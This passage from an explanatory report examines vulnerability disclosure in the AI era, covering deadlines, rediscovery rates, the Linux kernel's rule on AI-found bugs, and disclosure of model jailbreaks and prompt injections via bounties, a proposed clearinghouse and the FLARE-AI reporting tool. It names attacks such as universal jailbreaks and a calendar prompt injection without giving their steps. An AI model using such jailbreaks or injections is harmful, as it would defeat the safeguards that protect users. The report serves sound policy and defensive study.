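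### Whether deadlines speed up fixes

There is some evidence that disclosure deadlines lead to faster patches. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) studied patch releases and estimated that disclosure raised the chance of a patch at any given moment to nearly two and a half times its previous level. This estimate is for publication itself, but it supports the idea that a credible threat of publication would matter too.

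Project Zero said in January 2020 that developers were meeting its 90-day deadline for 97.7% of the vulnerabilities it reported. Security Magazine quotes this figure and the team's remark that developers had become much faster. The figure shows that most large developers could meet the deadline, but there is no comparison group, and they may have hurried partly because Google was asking.

Anthropic's results are much less encouraging. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for only 629, or about 12%. Some reports were only days old, and those it sent without outside checking may include false alarms. Even so, AI is finding flaws much faster than the projects' maintainers, who are often unpaid, are fixing them. In the model's terms, *ℓ* may have risen without *k* falling nearly as far.

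Anthropic has been slow to enforce its deadlines. When it announced that it was cutting its limit from 90 days to 30, it was still holding serious reports that had passed the 90-day limit, and it gave the maintainers another 30 days before publication. This was considerate, but developers have less reason to hurry if deadlines often slip.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that, in return, Anthropic will give maintainers a patch or other protection where it can, and will agree on a manageable pace before sending a project a large batch of reports. Anthropic will also negotiate longer timelines for critical infrastructure and for flaws that require changes to an internet standard.

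Developers consulted by Project Zero had warned that cutting the deadline immediately would expose unfixed flaws, and that they might have to fix Google's reports before more dangerous ones from other people. According to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins expected maintainers to "burn out and give up". The deadline doesn't help a maintainer who can't finish a patch in 30 days under any pressure, and the flaw becomes public before users have a patch.

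### The chance that someone else finds the flaw

Older estimates of how often vulnerabilities are rediscovered were reassuringly low. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied a private collection of exploits and estimated that outsiders find about 5.7% of the vulnerabilities they used in a year.

If outsiders find a share *a* of flaws each year at a steady rate, the chance that they find a given flaw within *d* days is 1 − (1 − *a*)^(*d*/365). At RAND's rate this comes to about 1.4% over 90 days. The other rows below are hypothetical.

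| Rate of rediscovery | 14 days | 30 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% a year | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| 50% a year | 3% | 6% | 11% | 16% |
| Half every 30 days | 28% | 50% | 75% | 87.5% |

At the old rediscovery rate, cutting the window from 90 days to 30 prevents rediscovery in about one case in a hundred, which would hardly justify the shorter deadline. At a rate of 50% a year, the cut prevents it in about one case in ten. At 50% every 30 days, the cut prevents it in more than a third of cases, but people would still rediscover half the flaws during a 30-day embargo, so even that length is doubtful.

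Nobody has published a good current estimate of how often people independently find the same flaw, but there are signs that the rate is far above RAND's estimate. According to The Decoder, Anand reported a critical flaw in an online shop in April 2026 and learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. The researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed on a five-day embargo for a Linux vulnerability called Dirty Frag, but other people independently found and published the same type of flaw within hours, before any Linux distributor had a patch ready.

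People remember these cases because they are striking. Google's *Expanding Transparency* gives a broader figure of 15 times as many duplicate reports to the company's bounty programme as in 2023. But a programme that receives more reports will also receive more duplicates, and Google does not give the total number of reports. Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery but gives no number.

Most known duplicate discoveries come from honest finders, because attackers don't file reports. If ten people report a flaw, it is reasonable to suspect that others have found it and kept quiet, but the reports can't show how many. A rediscovery harms users only if the finder attacks them, sells the flaw or publishes it before the fix.

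### The oss-security debate

*Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026) started a debate among open-source maintainers on 28 April 2026 on oss-security, a public mailing list for vulnerabilities in open-source software. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for large projects, including the cloud software OpenStack, was tempted to treat any flaw found with a language model as easy for others to find, and to stop keeping such reports under embargo.

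The next day, Stanley gave three reasons for making reports public on receipt. His team had so many private reports that people were breaking embargoes by accident. Developers were pasting embargoed reports into public chatbots to get help with fixes. If reports were public, many more people could help write patches.

Jacob Bachmeyer (2026) wrote that people should consider vulnerabilities found with a model "already publicly known", because anyone who asks a similar question should expect a similar answer. He later added that several groups using AI had reported the same flaw while the first report was still under embargo. Willy Tarreau, a Linux kernel maintainer, had already begun removing unnecessary details from his patch descriptions and releasing the patches quickly. "Embargoes now play against security," Tarreau (2026) wrote, because users stay exposed to anyone lucky enough to find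 the same problem.

The 14-day limit raised in the debate was already the longest embargo allowed for issues sent to the lists (Dahlman, 2026). Greg Dahlman cited it in response to Stanley's fear that a chatbot would learn an embargoed flaw and repeat it to other customers. Training a new model takes far longer than 14 days, and probably longer than 90. Stanley's colleagues put the delay at around six months and added that some business contracts forbid the operator from training on customers' text.

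Bachmeyer was more worried about someone breaking into the chatbot service. If developers routinely pasted secret vulnerabilities into it, attackers would have a strong reason to target it, so he thought using any cloud model should count as breaking the embargo. Under CERT/CC's terms this seems right, unless the operator has agreed to keep the secret. But the vulnerability would not yet be public, because no member of the public would have learned of it. A model running on the developer's own computer avoids the problem.

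Dahlman also disputed that all AI-found flaws are equally easy to find. Anyone can probably find a flaw that a small free model finds on a home computer, but perhaps not one that cost Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars in computing. Tarreau replied to this kind of argument that a determined attacker can run a small model many times. Both could be right about different flaws, and a maintainer who receives a report usually can't tell how much the finder spent.

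Dahlman's other objection, which is harder to answer, was that models had made flaws much easier to find but not equally easy to fix, and that publishing every report would force maintainers to keep dropping their other work for emergencies. An account posting from the sales address of a company called ROI AI (2026) objected that public reports also help attackers directly. The account said it already used AI to search public bug reports and code comments for vulnerabilities that careless engineers had revealed. Bachmeyer suspected that he was arguing with a marketing bot, but the method it described would work regardless of who wrote the message.

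ROI AI also complained that OpenStack had made one of its serious reports public. In a message quoted by Bachmeyer, ROI AI said it would not have reported the flaw if it had known the report would be made public. A drawback of publishing reports on receipt is that some finders will stop reporting to a project that ignores their wishes.

In the end, Stanley decided to keep using embargoes but to continue telling colleagues to avoid them unless necessary and to be careful about what they typed into shared AI services.

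### The Linux kernel's rule on AI-found bugs

The Linux kernel project made a bigger change. On 6 May, Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, proposed a rule that a security bug found by AI "is public". He was responding to Tarreau's patch to the project's instructions. Tarreau (2026) replied in *Documentation* that the rule would help the security team a lot. By 20 May, Coopersmith (2026) could point the oss-security list to the kernel's instructions and to similar views among the maintainers of three DNS servers.

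Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* now tells people who found a bug with AI assistance that they "must treat it as public", because the security team finds that several researchers tend to report such bugs at once, often on the same day. In a message quoted by Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*, Torvalds added that finders can't see what others have already reported on a private list, so maintainers spend their time sorting duplicates.

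Under the rule, finders should describe the bug openly but withhold the reproducer, the code that triggers it, until a maintainer asks for it privately. The kernel team is therefore trying to let the public know about the bug while delaying a public exploit, as Lynn and Kaminsky did with their talks. This will not delay an attacker for long if a model can write the reproducer from the description, which the team notes AI tools can often do.

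Unlike CERT/CC and the CVE Program, the kernel team presumes that a vulnerability is public based on how someone found it, even if only one person knows about it. This presumption suits a project where thousands of people search the same open code, but it would be much weaker for a closed product that few outsiders can examine.

Bugs that people find without AI can still have a short embargo. The kernel team will hold back a finished fix for up to 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases. This period starts when the release process for the fix begins, so it does not limit how long maintainers can take to write the fix.

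### Why jailbreaks fit fixed windows badly

A fixed disclosure window makes sense if the developer can finish a fix before it ends and publication then does more good than harm. A prompt injection that depends on a fault in the surrounding software can meet both conditions, as Zenity's calendar attack on Comet eventually did. Many jailbreaks meet neither, because a fix may stop only the reported examples, and publication then gives attackers a working technique on a date they can plan for.

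Transluce separates security vulnerabilities from other flaws. It counts a flaw as a security vulnerability if people widely agree that it is undesirable, attackers could soon use it to do concrete harm, and a specific, feasible fix exists. Ordinary security flaws usually qualify, and so do the most serious weaknesses in a model's safeguards, such as universal jailbreaks. Transluce normally publishes security vulnerabilities within 60 days of telling the developer.

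Transluce calls most other problems behavioural flaws, such as flattery, manipulation, and bad responses to people in distress. It decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing, depending on whether a fix is likely during the wait and whether secrecy would protect anyone. Telling the public that a chatbot flatters people gives attackers almost nothing they can use, and it lets customers choose a different chatbot.

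Transluce's definition lists universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities but also requires a specific fix, which a universal jailbreak may not have, as Zou and colleagues showed in 2023 and AISI's repeated successes against GPT-5.6 suggest. Read strictly, that requirement would leave some of the most dangerous jailbreaks with no fixed disclosure window. Transluce probably intends them to count as security vulnerabilities because of their severity, since it lists them explicitly.

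The 60-day window also does not require Transluce to publish full directions for reproducing an attack. It can permanently withhold details that would mainly help people do harm, such as instructions for making chemical weapons, especially if the model is downloadable and nobody can fix existing copies. It may also withhold some attack prompts so it can later test whether a fix works.

Disclosure windows are harder to set for jailbreaks that work on several companies' models, because each company needs a different amount of time. Transluce may warn the other companies, but its policy does not specify whether each gets a separate 60 days. Publishing as soon as the fastest developer is ready leaves the others exposed, but waiting for the slowest could delay publication indefinitely. Transluce may also give no warning to a developer that has a pattern of retaliating against researchers or does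 not offer them safe harbour (a promise not to take legal action over good-faith work).

The right length for a disclosure window also depends on discoverability, one of the axes of Anthropic's severity scale. If a jailbreak took specialists months to find, keeping it private might protect people for much longer than 60 days.

### Confidentiality agreements with no end date

OpenAI and Anthropic run bounties for weapons jailbreaks under confidentiality obligations that do not end after a set period or when the developer has a fix. Anthropic forbids participants to reveal even resolved jailbreaks without its express consent, and OpenAI's agreement covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications", according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave.

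A permanent ban on releasing a model's answers about weapons is easier to defend than a 60-day ban, because the answers would still be dangerous after the vulnerability is fixed.

A permanent ban on saying that the jailbreak existed is much harder to justify. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that such terms protect developers' reputations more than the public, since neither officials nor customers can learn how often the safeguards fail or how quickly the developer responds. The agreements also leave unclear whether a finder can warn a second company whose model has the same weakness, and they discourage some capable people from taking part. Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asked why anyone would sign such an agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

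A finder who refuses to sign a confidentiality agreement may post the jailbreak on social media or sell it. Anthropic has warned that a lack of well-paid, legitimate channels could push some people towards the black market. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential but let finders describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable period. They would also let finders inform governments and other affected developers at any time.

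Other recipients of vulnerability reports ask for much less. The Linux kernel's security team does not sign confidentiality agreements, but it does itself promise to keep the finder's private messages confidential forever. From 1 December 2026, Google will automatically publish, 30 days after the fix, new reports that earn at least $10,000 from its main bounty programme. That rule depends on a fix, so it would be difficult to apply to jailbreaks.

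### The clearinghouse proposal and FLARE-AI

In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed an independent clearinghouse for flaws in AI models. It would accept reports year-round and check the senders' identities. Outside specialists would help grade each jailbreak on a common scale, so developers would no longer be the only judges of their own failures. The clearinghouse would tell every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. It would then help finders publish, pay them from a fund supported by the developers, and release statistics on how long each model took to fix.

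A clearinghouse would solve the problem of warning several companies about one jailbreak. It would also store the most dangerous working prompts in one place, making it an attractive target for attackers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest an embargo long enough for a reasonable fix but do not specify a length, so the clearinghouse would still have to decide what to do when no complete fix exists.

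Telling governments at the same time as developers could be the most contentious part of the scheme. After what followed Amazon's finding about Claude Fable 5, a developer might expect any serious report to lead to an export order, which would give it a strong reason not to take part.

Competing companies have already agreed to share some of this work. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members have agreed to exchange safety information. For ordinary software, about 20 organisations, including these three companies or their parent firms, launched Akrites on 25 June 2026. *Policy Pulse* describes it as a shared security response team that gives critical open-source projects a single disclosure process, but no comparable team yet receives jailbreak reports.

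FLARE-AI, the reporting tool that Longpre and colleagues built, would make part of a clearinghouse's job easier. A finder answers a few questions about the type of flaw, and the form then shows only the fields that apply. Six fields are compulsory. The tool produces a standard report that software can read. The finder can send it to several developers and coordinators at once, including CERT/CC, or download it and send it privately.

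FLARE-AI's design responds to complaints from both developers and finders. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model's version and whether the finder used a website, an API or another company's product, but most existing forms collect only the model's name. Finders wanted to know what would happen to their reports. Of the 12 systems surveyed, 9 allowed public disclosure and 8 coordinated with other organisations, but only 3 accepted anonymous reports. FLARE-AI accepts them too. It also warns finders about material that is illegal to possess, such as child sexual abuse images, which they could otherwise attach as evidence.

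FLARE-AI does not publish reports or set an embargo, so a finder who uses it to send one jailbreak to four developers has to agree on a disclosure date with each of them, or ask CERT/CC to do so.
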